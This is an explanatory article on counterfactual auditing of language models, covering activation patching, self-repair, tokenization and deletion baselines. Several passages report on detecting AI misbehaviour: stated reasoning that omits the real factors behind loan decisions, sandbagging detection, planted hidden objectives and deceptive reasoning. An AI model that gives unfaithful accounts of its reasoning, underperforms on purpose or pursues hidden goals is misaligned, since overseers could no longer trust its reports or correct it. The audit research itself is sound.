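# How model architecture affects counterfactual auditing of frontier AI models

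## What is a counterfactual audit, and what makes an intervention clean?

A counterfactual audit is a test of an AI model that changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The principle is older than AI. To find out whether landlords discriminate, for example, researchers send them pairs of letters that differ only in the sender's name and compare the replies. With a language model, an auditor can also rewrite the reasoning the model produces before answering, or overwrite the numbers it computes internally. How much an auditor can learn from such a test depends on the model's architecture, meaning its parts and the routes by which information passes between them.

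Auditing is one part of oversight. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term to cover auditing before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, it concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that will probably erode unless someone acts to preserve them. Some of these properties are architectural, such as reasoning and memory in readable text.

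### The parts of a language model

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, here a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A large model can have eighty or more layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the running sum at each token's position the residual stream.

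Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. This lets the position where the model must write "approve" or "reject" pick up a name from two hundred tokens earlier. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new text follows them, serving software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. An MLP processes each position separately and consists of many simple units, called neurons.

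After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine a probability for each token. The software picks the next token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Many current models write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The CoT consists of ordinary tokens that later forward passes take in along with the user's text, so it can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Information can also reach the answer through the model's internal vectors without appearing in the CoT.

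### Three places to intervene

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and an auditor wants to know whether the applicant's name affects the decision. The auditor prepares two copies of one application that differ only in the applicant's name, which is Anna in one and Aisha in the other.

In the simplest test, the auditor changes only the input text, submits both copies and compares the decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated such tests and ran them on seven models, with inputs that included 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Adding one sentence about religious affiliation to one of these applications changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Over the whole set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses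 where the decision flipped. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one copy and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

The auditor can also leave the application unchanged and edit the model's written reasoning, for instance by changing "the debt is too high" to "the debt is manageable" and letting the model continue from there. If the decision stays the same, it probably did not depend on that sentence.

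The last place an auditor can intervene is inside the network. The auditor leaves the text unchanged and overwrites an internal vector in the Aisha run with the corresponding vector from the Anna run. Once a text edit has established that the name matters, an internal edit can show which layers and positions carry the name's influence, and so where a developer might remove it.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

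A bank's past records could show that people with some names get fewer loans, but family background influences both a person's name and their income, so the records alone don't separate the effects of the two. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes a correlation with the name from the effect of the name. P(approve | name = Aisha) is the approval rate among applications from people named Aisha. A counterfactual audit measures P(approve | do(name = Aisha)), which is the approval rate when somebody writes that name into every application and leaves the rest unchanged.

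The same mistake is possible when studying a model's internals. A researcher can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the applicant's ethnicity from a vector in layer 30. If the probe succeeds, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking correlation for causation as the typical pitfall of probing and advises researchers to follow a probe with an intervention. Neural networks are unusually well suited to interventions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the forward pass as a deterministic causal model in which the prompt is set from outside and determines every internal value. The operation do(a := v) overwrites one of those values, and everything downstream is recomputed.

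### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard form of internal intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, which in the loan case look like this:

1. Run the model on the Anna application, the "clean" prompt, and save the internal values.
2. Run it on the Aisha application, the "corrupted" prompt, and record the output.
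3. Run the Aisha application again, but at one chosen layer and position put in the value saved from the Anna run, and let the later layers compute onwards from it.

"Clean" and "corrupted" are just conventional labels. The auditor then needs to measure the output as a number, commonly the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "reject". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this logit difference to a probability because components add to logits roughly linearly. Adding the same 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

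To compare components, researchers scale the result so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean output in full:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for Anna, −1.0 for Aisha, and 2.0 for Aisha with the patch. The effect is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. Copying that one vector moved the output three quarters of the way from Aisha's rejection to Anna's clean result.

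Repeating the procedure at every layer and position produces a map of effects. Patching the name's position before the first layer must give an effect of exactly 1, because the prompts differ only there. Patching the final position after the last layer must also give 1, because only that vector determines the next token. The effects between these two points show where the information about the name travels and at which layers it moves. The effects do not add up to 1, because the same information is measured at every layer it passes through.

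The direction of copying also matters, because an auditor who patches in only one direction can miss an important component. Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B. If the output needs both, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either is enough, corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works, so only restoring A reveals its role.

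Ablation, an older technique, removes or neutralises a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. It is less precise than patching. The vector at the name's position also holds information about the text's language and the kind of document, and zeroing the vector destroys that information too. A patch from a matched prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

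### Five conditions for a clean intervention

An intervention is clean if it is addressable, isolated, in-distribution, repeatable and affordable. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, leaving the auditor with no result or with one that has more than one interpretation.

A factor is *addressable* if it exists as a variable in the system and the auditor can set it. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, also requires the computation to depend on the variable, so that changing it necessarily affects what follows. Even tokenization can prevent a factor from being addressable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, left some comparisons on Google's Gemma model blank because their task required patching a two-digit number such as 42 as a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers into several tokens. An outside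 auditor who can only send text to a model cannot address its internal values.

*Isolated* means that only the factor under test changes. This is hard to achieve in text because a new first name, for example, may also suggest a different religion, class or age. Arcuschin and colleagues used one language model to write their edits and another to judge whether each edit had altered anything besides its target, and this check removed 42% of the candidate factors. The judge came within one rating point of human annotators 80% of the time, so some faulty edits will have survived. Edits can also change the length of the text. If the new name takes up more tokens than the old one, every later token shifts and the positions in the two runs no longer correspond. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by swapping only words of equal token length. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which patches between honest and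 deceptive continuations of a model's reasoning, adds sentences to the honest one when it is too short, so that each position in the deceptive sentence has a counterpart.

An intervention is *in-distribution* if it keeps the model in states like those that occurred in training. A patch can fail this condition even when it combines two normal states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the normal states for some category fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. The paper also reports such departures in three common intervention methods applied to real networks. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is pernicious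 if it activates pathways that play no part in normal operation, because the patch may then produce the behaviour the researcher predicted through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

The effect on conclusions can be large. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 XL for the layers that recall facts, once by adding random noise to the subject of a sentence and once by swapping in another subject. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, and they offer tentative evidence that noise pushes the model off-distribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) guards against this by requiring edits to stay within observed ranges of activation. That rule would still allow the point (r, r) in the disc example, because both coordinates lie within their usual ranges. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, compares the whole patched value with the component's normal mean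 and covariance and flags it beyond a distance of 2. That threshold suits a single number better than a vector of thousands, whose ordinary values tend to lie much farther than 2 from their mean.

*Repeatable* means that running the same case again gives the same result. Suppose a model approves an identical application in eight runs out of ten. Two unedited runs will then disagree 32% of the time, so one approval for Anna and one rejection for Aisha is weak evidence that the name changed the decision. Statistics over many applications can compensate for this noise. Arcuschin and colleagues counted flips in each direction, because noise should produce both directions about equally often. When they repeated the loan audit of one model with five random seeds, they found gender bias every time and a bias towards proficient English four times out of five, and no run contradicted another.

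*Feasible* means that the auditor can run enough interventions to support a conclusion. Text edits require two model answers per case. Searching the model's internals takes far more computation, and substitutes that take less introduce errors.

### Self-repair

Ablation has another weakness, even when the auditor removes exactly the intended part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates, an effect usually called self-repair.

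*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers use as a test bed. The model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads help produce that name. In the intact model, the logit of the right name is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one. Deleting all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, about a ninth, because eight backup heads take over. Deleting the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An auditor who deleted only the three heads would therefore badly underestimate their importance.

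Compensation is rarely complete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that it occurs in many later-layer heads but is imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% of the lost effect being restored, so the original component is still detectable in most cases.

Researchers disagree about how self-repair works. Gong and colleagues describe backups that can lie dormant until the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts push against the signal all the time, and that deletion only releases that push. If the signal is weakened gradually, the response of a dormant part should stay flat and then rise, whereas the response of a part that is always pushing should change linearly. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a true-or-false task. They fitted lines to the responses at three signal strengths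 and used them to predict the responses at strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of the response's range. This is good evidence that the compensating parts are always active on this task, though it does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere. On either account, deleting a single component is a poor measure of its importance. The auditor learns more by weakening the signal in steps, or by removing a component together with its likely backups.

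### The cost of a full search, and a shortcut

In a model with 80 layers, patching the residual stream once at every layer and position of a 200-token loan application takes 80 × 200 = 16,000 forward passes for one pair of prompts. A hundred pairs take 1.6 million. Patching individual neurons would take even more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in one 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

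Attribution patching avoids the sweep with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of the output with respect to an internal value gives the rate at which the output would respond to a very small change in that value, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all values at once. The estimate multiplies this rate by the size of the change that a real patch would make:

estimated effect = (patched-in value − original value) × gradient

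For vectors, we multiply coordinate by coordinate and add the products. Two forward passes supply the values and one backward pass supplies the gradients, so three passes estimate what would otherwise take 16,000. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank components, then apply real patching to those at the top. This removes false positives, but it misses any component that the estimate ranked too low to be tested.

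Such misses occur because the estimate assumes a linear response. An attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at its ends. At an input of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If a patch moves the input to −2, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02, but the weight falls by 0.88. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses and corrected them by recomputing the attention weights exactly. They also found misses where a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the two effects are 1.0 and −0.9, their true sum is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the second by 10% shrinks the estimate to 0.01.

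Zhang and Wang measured the error in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components in each, the average error ranged from about 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They trace most of it to curvature in the network downstream of the patch, and use a second-order term to flag doubtful estimates and correct them. On the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2, a five-step version of the correction cut the error from 18% to 3%. On factual recall in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it cut the error only from 61% to 57%.

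The reliability of patching estimates also doesn't carry over from one architecture to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimates with real patching in models that control robots from images and verbal commands. In one of them, π0.5, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the real patching results (r = 0.089), and they had the wrong sign for changes to directions in the command. An auditor therefore has to check the estimates against real patches in each new architecture before trusting them.

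### What auditors use these tests for

One use of counterfactual audits is to find factors that influence a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. In the loan audit by Arcuschin and colleagues, five of the seven models favoured female applicants by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, usually without citing gender. To see what their method would miss, the researchers instructed a model to apply secret biases they had chosen, and the method detected 85% of them. The method can only find factors that a person or model has proposed.

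Internal interventions can also reduce the bias an audit finds. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reported differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender once hiring prompts included realistic details such as company culture. Neutralising the directions in the model's internal vectors that track race and gender reduced the bias to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all.

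Auditors also look for behaviour that a model hides. In December 2025, UK AISI published an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted three hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two open models. They compared each model's internal features with a library built from four other models and searched whatever the library could not account for. The planted mechanism ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds per model). Intervening at runtime reduced the planted behaviour to zero for all three objectives in both models, without affecting control prompts.

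These were small models with artificial objectives, and the researchers knew what they had planted. Taylor (2026), summarising *Loss of Oversight*, similarly says that across the field, developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced internal methods are still experimental and not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

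## How do tokenization and deletion limit the edits an auditor can make to a text?

An auditor can edit a word in a loan application in two basic ways, by replacing it or deleting it. Because a model processes text as tokens rather than letters, replacing one name with another can change the number of tokens and their positions. Deleting the name leaves a gap, and whatever the auditor puts there may be an input that never appeared in the model's training data.

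### How a tokenizer splits two names

Most models use subword tokenization, in which common words are single tokens and rarer words break into pieces. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) noted that all leading language models still relied on it. The usual algorithm is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls the de facto standard. BPE starts from single characters and counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in a large body of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size, usually between 30,000 and 300,000 entries.

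Suppose the text consists of the word "Sarah" 50 times, "fish" 40 times and "Aisha" twice. Each adjacent pair of letters in "Sarah" occurs 50 times, so the first four merges assemble the whole name. The pairs i-s and s-h occur 42 times each, so the next two merges produce "ish", and a seventh produces "fish". If the vocabulary is then full, "Sarah" is one token but "Aisha" is three ("A", "ish" and "a"), even though both names have five letters, because "Aisha" was too rare to get its own entry.

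Real tokenizers work the same way on far more text. Most of the documents developers train on are in English, so tokenizers are more likely to split names from other languages into several tokens. In an audit for ethnic bias, the number of tokens in a name will therefore tend to vary with ethnicity, the factor under test.

### When positions stop matching

With the toy vocabulary extended by a few ordinary words, the two versions of a short sentence look like this:

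| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | Applicant | Sarah | has | no | debts | | |
| Aisha | Applicant | A | ish | a | has | no | debts |

Patching position 5 from the Sarah run into the Aisha run would put the vector for "debts" where the vector for "has" belongs. If the output changes, the auditor can't tell whether the name or the misplaced word caused the change. The Sarah run also has no position 6 or 7 to copy from.

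The auditor can still patch the last token before the answer, because it has the same role in both prompts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream only there. This shows at which layer the information has arrived, but not which positions it passed through. To trace the route, the auditor has to align the two prompts, and there are three common ways to do this.

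**Matching token counts.** The auditor uses only pairs of names with the same number of tokens. This gives the cleanest comparison but can discard much of the material. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models infer what a drug does from its ending, as in "-cillin". It replaced the stem, the ending or both in the names of 653 real drugs with invented ones of controlled length, making ten variants per drug. On a multiple-choice task, the model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 206 of the drugs mainly by the ending and 157 by the name as a whole. An invented name with as many letters as the real one can still have a different number of tokens, so an auditor who wants to patch these variants position by position also has to filter them by token count.

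Such a filter also skews the sample of pairs. An auditor who keeps only one-token names tests the names that were most common in the tokenizer's training text, and could completely miss a bias against unfamiliar names.

**Padding** means lengthening the shorter text until both have the same number of tokens, as *The Point of No Return* does with honest continuations. Tokens at the same position may still play different roles, such as a verb in one sentence and a comma in the other. This matters less in that work, because it traces the commitment to deceive to a whole sentence rather than a particular token, and so adds up its scores over the sentence. In a loan application, padding would mean giving Sarah a title or a middle name, which adds information.

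An auditor can align texts by role, labelling stretches of text by function and matching the labels. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) do this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, using what they call a schema. In their sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled "subject", although the second is longer. They score the importance of each connection between model components at the token level, add up the scores within each labelled span, and average over examples. Labels written by a language model gave results about as faithful to the full model's behaviour as labels written by people did.

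Adding up scores can hide effects, because a component that pushes the output up at one token and down at the next may have a total near zero. Haklay and colleagues measured this cancellation in a more extreme case, where scores are summed over all positions in a text. They ranked the connections in GPT-2 small twice, once letting opposite signs cancel and once using absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% between lists made by the same method from different samples. Summing only within a span should hide less, but effects can still cancel across the tokens of a three-token name, which can't happen with a one-token name.

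A finer version of the same repair maps each position in one text to the proportional position in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses prompts with fixed section headings and interpolates positions between the headings. If a section runs from position 20 to 30 in one prompt and from 20 to 35 in the other, position 24 is four tenths of the way through and maps to position 26. The sections line up, but individual words within them may not.

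A cruder option is to patch only the last token of the name, one of the positions tested in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The model has processed the whole name by that token, so much of the relevant information may be there. But later positions can also attend directly to "A" and "ish", which the patch leaves unchanged, so the measured effect may be too small.

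### Tokenization can change the answer by itself

Even an auditor who never looks inside the model has to consider token counts. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much the probability of a string of characters depends on whether the string has its own token. A perfect model would show no difference, since the characters are the same. An untrained model that gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability would give a word probability 1/32,000 if it is one token and (1/32,000)² if it is two. The difference in log-probability is ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, where each nat is a factor of about 2.7.

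Measuring the effect in a trained model is harder. Words with their own token are more frequent than words without one, so a simple comparison would confuse tokenization with frequency. Training a second model for every word would be far too expensive. Lesci and colleagues instead used a regression-discontinuity design, a method economists use when a fixed cutoff decides who receives a treatment. BPE adds its entries in order, so every candidate has a rank. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the candidate ranked just inside the limit gets a token and the one just outside doesn't, although the two are nearly alike in frequency. If log-probability changes smoothly with rank, a sudden jump at the cutoff must come from tokenization:

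average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × W

Here f is a smooth function, W is 1 for candidates inside the vocabulary and 0 for those outside, and ψ is the size of the jump. The researchers fitted this to a window of 5,000 candidates around the cutoff.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the cutoff and −10.60 for those just outside. This jump of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. With WordPiece, a related tokenizer that scores pairs differently, the jump was 2.51 nats. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The bias fell sharply at the beginning of training and then grew slowly in the small model. In the larger models, it didn't appear to shrink as training went on.

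These are small models trained mainly on English, and the estimate applies to strings near the cutoff, so the figures don't carry over directly to a frontier model. But the bias differed little between the models of 340 million and 850 million parameters, so it may not vanish with size.

The effect on an audit depends on whether the model has to write the name or only read it. If the model has to write the name, for instance to say which of two applicants it would shortlist, part of any preference for Sarah could come from her name being a single token. The auditor can avoid this by labelling the applicants 1 and 2 and swapping the labels between runs. If the name appears only in the input and the model answers "approve" or "reject", the possible answers are the same in both runs and most of this bias cancels out. Lesci and colleagues measured how likely a model is to write a string, so their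 result doesn't show how much splitting an input name into several tokens affects a decision.

Tokenization also complicates edits to written reasoning. How BPE tokenizes a piece of text depends on the characters that follow it. Minixhofer and colleagues give the example of "Wor", which is a token in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", where the token is "World". An auditor who cuts off a model's reasoning in the middle of a word, or just after a space, may therefore leave the model with a sequence of tokens that rarely preceded the natural continuation in training. Cutting at the end of a sentence is safer.

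### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. It reads text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values, and each English letter takes one byte. "Sarah" and "Aisha" therefore have five positions each, and the auditor can target every letter. Names with the same number of letters can still differ in length. "Zoe" is three bytes long and "Zoë" is four, because the usual encoding uses two bytes for the accented letter.

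A typical subword covers about four bytes, so a 200-token loan application takes up roughly 800 positions in a byte-level model. If the model has 80 layers, patching each layer and position once would take 64,000 forward passes instead of 16,000, and each pass would process a longer sequence.

*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) compared byte and subword models of up to 3 billion parameters. The byte models predicted text better at equal parameter counts, because they use more computation per sentence, but the subword models were always better at equal training compute. The byte models were clearly better at tasks that involve manipulating letters and words, where the 1-billion-parameter version scored 99.6% and its subword counterpart 76.4%.

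A byte model may still group letters into larger units internally. When Wang and colleagues had one copy a string of words with the spaces removed, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words. They then forced 7 of the model's 28 layers to work on averages of spans about four bytes long, and performance barely fell. An auditor who patches the "s" of "Aisha" in those layers may therefore find little effect, because the model has already combined the name's letters at another position. The auditor has to find these units by experiment, whereas with a subword tokenizer they could look up the units in a list.

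### Models that set their own boundaries

Several recent designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes into chunks inside the model. A small network reads the bytes, a large network processes one vector per chunk, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. The designs differ in how they determine where a chunk begins.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, use a separate small language model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is. A new chunk starts where the uncertainty crosses a threshold, so the large network runs more often on text that is hard to predict. In H-Net, by Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, the model learns the boundaries together with everything else. It computes a vector q for each byte and compares it with a vector k for the byte before:

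boundary score = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of q and k)

A score of at least 0.5 starts a new chunk. For example, a similarity of 0.6 gives a score of 0.2, so the current chunk continues, while a similarity of −0.2 gives a score of 0.6 and starts a new one.

BPE tokenizers commonly split text at spaces first, so a new name shifts the later words but leaves their tokens intact. If a model instead sets boundaries based on context, a new name can also change how it divides the text that follows. Pagnoni and colleagues observed a related effect, which they call entropy drift, in repetitive text such as multiple-choice questions. The later parts become more predictable, so the chunks grow longer. A model could likewise divide the second mention of an applicant's name differently depending on how predictable the name is.

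The later chunks in the two runs may then no longer correspond, and the large network may take more steps on one application than on the other. In that case, the edit changes the amount of computation as well as the name, so the auditor can't attribute a difference in output to the name alone. An auditor with access to the chunk boundaries can record them in both runs and exclude the pairs in which they differ, though this again narrows the sample.

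For their largest training run, Pagnoni and colleagues reset the small model's context at every line break to reduce entropy drift, which also stops an edit from moving boundaries past the end of its line. H-Net has no such reset, and the layers that feed its boundary scores carry information forward from all the earlier text. Unlike BPE, both designs set boundaries without looking ahead, so an edit never changes how the text before it is divided. Bolmo, the model by Minixhofer and colleagues, looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt. This lets it reproduce a subword tokenizer's boundaries with more than 99% accuracy, which also makes its own boundaries easier to predict.

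H-Net also blends each chunk's vector with those of earlier chunks when the boundary is uncertain. At a boundary score of 0.6, the result is 60% the current chunk's vector and 40% the running blend of earlier ones. A patch to one chunk can therefore affect the next through this blending, which ordinary transformers don't do.

H-Nets can be nested, so that a second stage groups the chunks of the first. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), which builds on H-Net, gives the example of two stages that each compress threefold, for about ninefold compression overall. With that much compression, a short name can share a vector with part of the next word. When that happens, the auditor cannot patch the name alone in the large network.

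These designs need much less computation than plain byte models. With equal training compute and 8 billion parameters, the Byte Latent Transformer averaged 61.1 on seven benchmarks and a Llama 3 model with a subword tokenizer averaged 60.0. Lengthening the chunks to an average of 8 bytes would save nearly half of the computation needed to run the model, with some loss of quality in certain tests. Hwang and colleagues compared a single-stage H-Net with subword baselines of up to 1.3 billion parameters, matching both data and compute. They found that the H-Net performed at least as well as the baselines and that plain byte models did much worse.

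A developer can convert an existing subword model into a byte-level model instead of training one from scratch. Minixhofer and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, using less than 1% of a typical training budget, and the converted model performed nearly as well as the original.

These models still generate text slowly because they write one byte at a time. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) presents faster variants that draft several bytes at once. One checks each draft against the full model and cuts estimated memory traffic by up to 77% without loss of quality. Another is faster still and cuts it by up to 92%, but performs somewhat worse.

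Comparisons between byte and subword models are easy to get wrong. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) trained a byte model and a subword model of about 350 million parameters on the same data in the same order. On code, the subword model scored 0.600 bits per byte (lower is better) when both models predicted matching stretches of text. Its score worsened to 0.843 when the test used windows longer than those it was trained on, which made the byte model appear better.

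### Deleting a word without adding something else

Replacing Sarah with Aisha measures the difference between two names, while deleting the name should measure what having any name contributes. (Serving systems also drop tokens, but they do so to save computation, and the auditor doesn't choose which.) Deletion is difficult because the auditor has to represent the absence of a name.

Deleting a name from an application to a bank can leave a grammatical sentence, such as "Applicant has no debts", or an ungrammatical one, such as "Ms has no debts". The model may react to the broken grammar. Replacing the name with a blank line or the word "redacted" turns the application into an anonymised or incomplete document, which a bank might treat differently.

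Inside the network, the auditor can set the name's vector to zero, but zero is a point in the space like any other, not a neutral value, and quite possibly no token's vector has ever been there. Using the average vector of many names has the same weakness. If half of the vectors lie near (1, 0) and the other half near (−1, 0), their average is near (0, 0), far from all of them.

Researchers in computer vision met this problem earlier. To find out which part of a photograph a classifier relied on, they commonly blacked out one region at a time. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that the black squares themselves influenced the result, an effect they called missingness bias. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in images and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a complete grid of pixels. Its predictions shifted towards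 classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. For example, it classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. By the time a quarter of an image was black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to its contents.

A vision transformer divides an image into squares and treats each one as a token with a label for its location. Attention can work on any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could delete the unwanted squares. The transformer often kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old.

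The bias was strong enough to make LIME, a common auditing tool, useless on ResNet-50. LIME scores the regions of an image by switching them off in many combinations. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the regions it picked out agreed hardly more from one colour to another than random choices would. They also removed the regions that LIME had ranked highest to see whether the prediction changed. LIME's choices did no better than random ones for ResNet-50, but they worked best for the transformer with dropped tokens.

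These comparisons change both the network and the method of removal, so they don't by themselves show which one mattered. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, its predictions became much more stable. The black squares had made its predictions unstable largely because it hadn't been trained on them. But retraining isn't a general solution for an auditor, since it produces a different model from the one under audit.

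### A learned value for "no information here"

Dropping tokens works less well in a causal language model, which predicts each token from those before it. The auditor can block attention to the name and leave every other token in place, but the model has learned only from unbroken text. Its training loss is the average of −log P(token | all earlier tokens), and the earlier tokens are always real, so this objective doesn't give the model a value that means "unknown".

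Masked language models learn to treat a special mask token as a missing piece of text. During training, this token replaces some of the original tokens, and the model has to recover them. In masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masks, the share of masked tokens varies from none to all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask token for attribution in Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. To measure how much a word in the prompt contributes, the auditor compares the model's output with the word present to its output with the word masked. The paper argues that this masked baseline is in-distribution by construction, because the model has learned what a masked position means.

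Whether a mask can serve as a baseline for a missing name depends on where masks appeared in the model's training text. The fastest variant by Kallini and colleagues also learns to fill in masks, but only in blocks of bytes that it is about to generate. The parts of the model that read the prompt receive complete text, so this mask doesn't give the auditor such a baseline.

With an ordinary causal model, replacing the name is often better than deleting it. The auditor can substitute many other names, matched for token count where the test requires it, and average the results. Every input is then a normal application, and the average shows how much the original name matters compared with others. It doesn't show what would happen if the application had no name.

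### Deleted content that the model can infer

Even a good mask leaves in place the information that other words carry about the masked word. If the auditor masks "Aisha" and the application later mentions "her husband" and a donation to a mosque, the model can still infer the applicant's gender and probable religion. Masked models are especially likely to do so because they are trained to recover missing words from context. A small effect after deletion can therefore mean either that the name is irrelevant or that the rest of the text makes it redundant. The same ambiguity arises when backup heads compensate for an ablated attention head.

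Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit with hospital notes in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*. They trained a model to predict, from notes written on the day of spine surgery, whether a patient would go home the next day. Of the 1,956 operations in the data, 438 led to next-day discharge. SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction, showed that the model relied on words such as "discharge" and "tomorrow", which partly gave away the answer because staff had already written down their plans.

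Cho and colleagues masked the telltale words in the training notes, such as "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", and retrained the model. They left the validation and test notes unchanged. The retrained model gave less weight to discharge words and more to descriptions of the patient's condition. Its probabilities were better calibrated, but it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. The researchers caution that masking reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, since a model may infer the masked words from the surrounding text, and that some of the words may reflect legitimate clinical planning.

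Their experiment compares two trained models and doesn't measure how much the second one inferred, but it shows how much information about an outcome can remain outside the notes. Models that used only structured records, such as procedure codes and demographics, and no notes reached an ROC-AUC of 0.92 to 0.95. In at least 92% of pairs made up of one patient who went home the next day and one who stayed longer, these models ranked the first patient as more likely to leave.

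An auditor can test for such leftovers by asking the model to guess the deleted item. If it guesses the applicant's gender correctly from the masked application more often than chance, the deletion was incomplete. The auditor can then also mask the pronouns, the title and the mention of the husband, but every further deletion makes the application less like the ones the model will process in use.

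## Will a case give the same result when an auditor runs it again?

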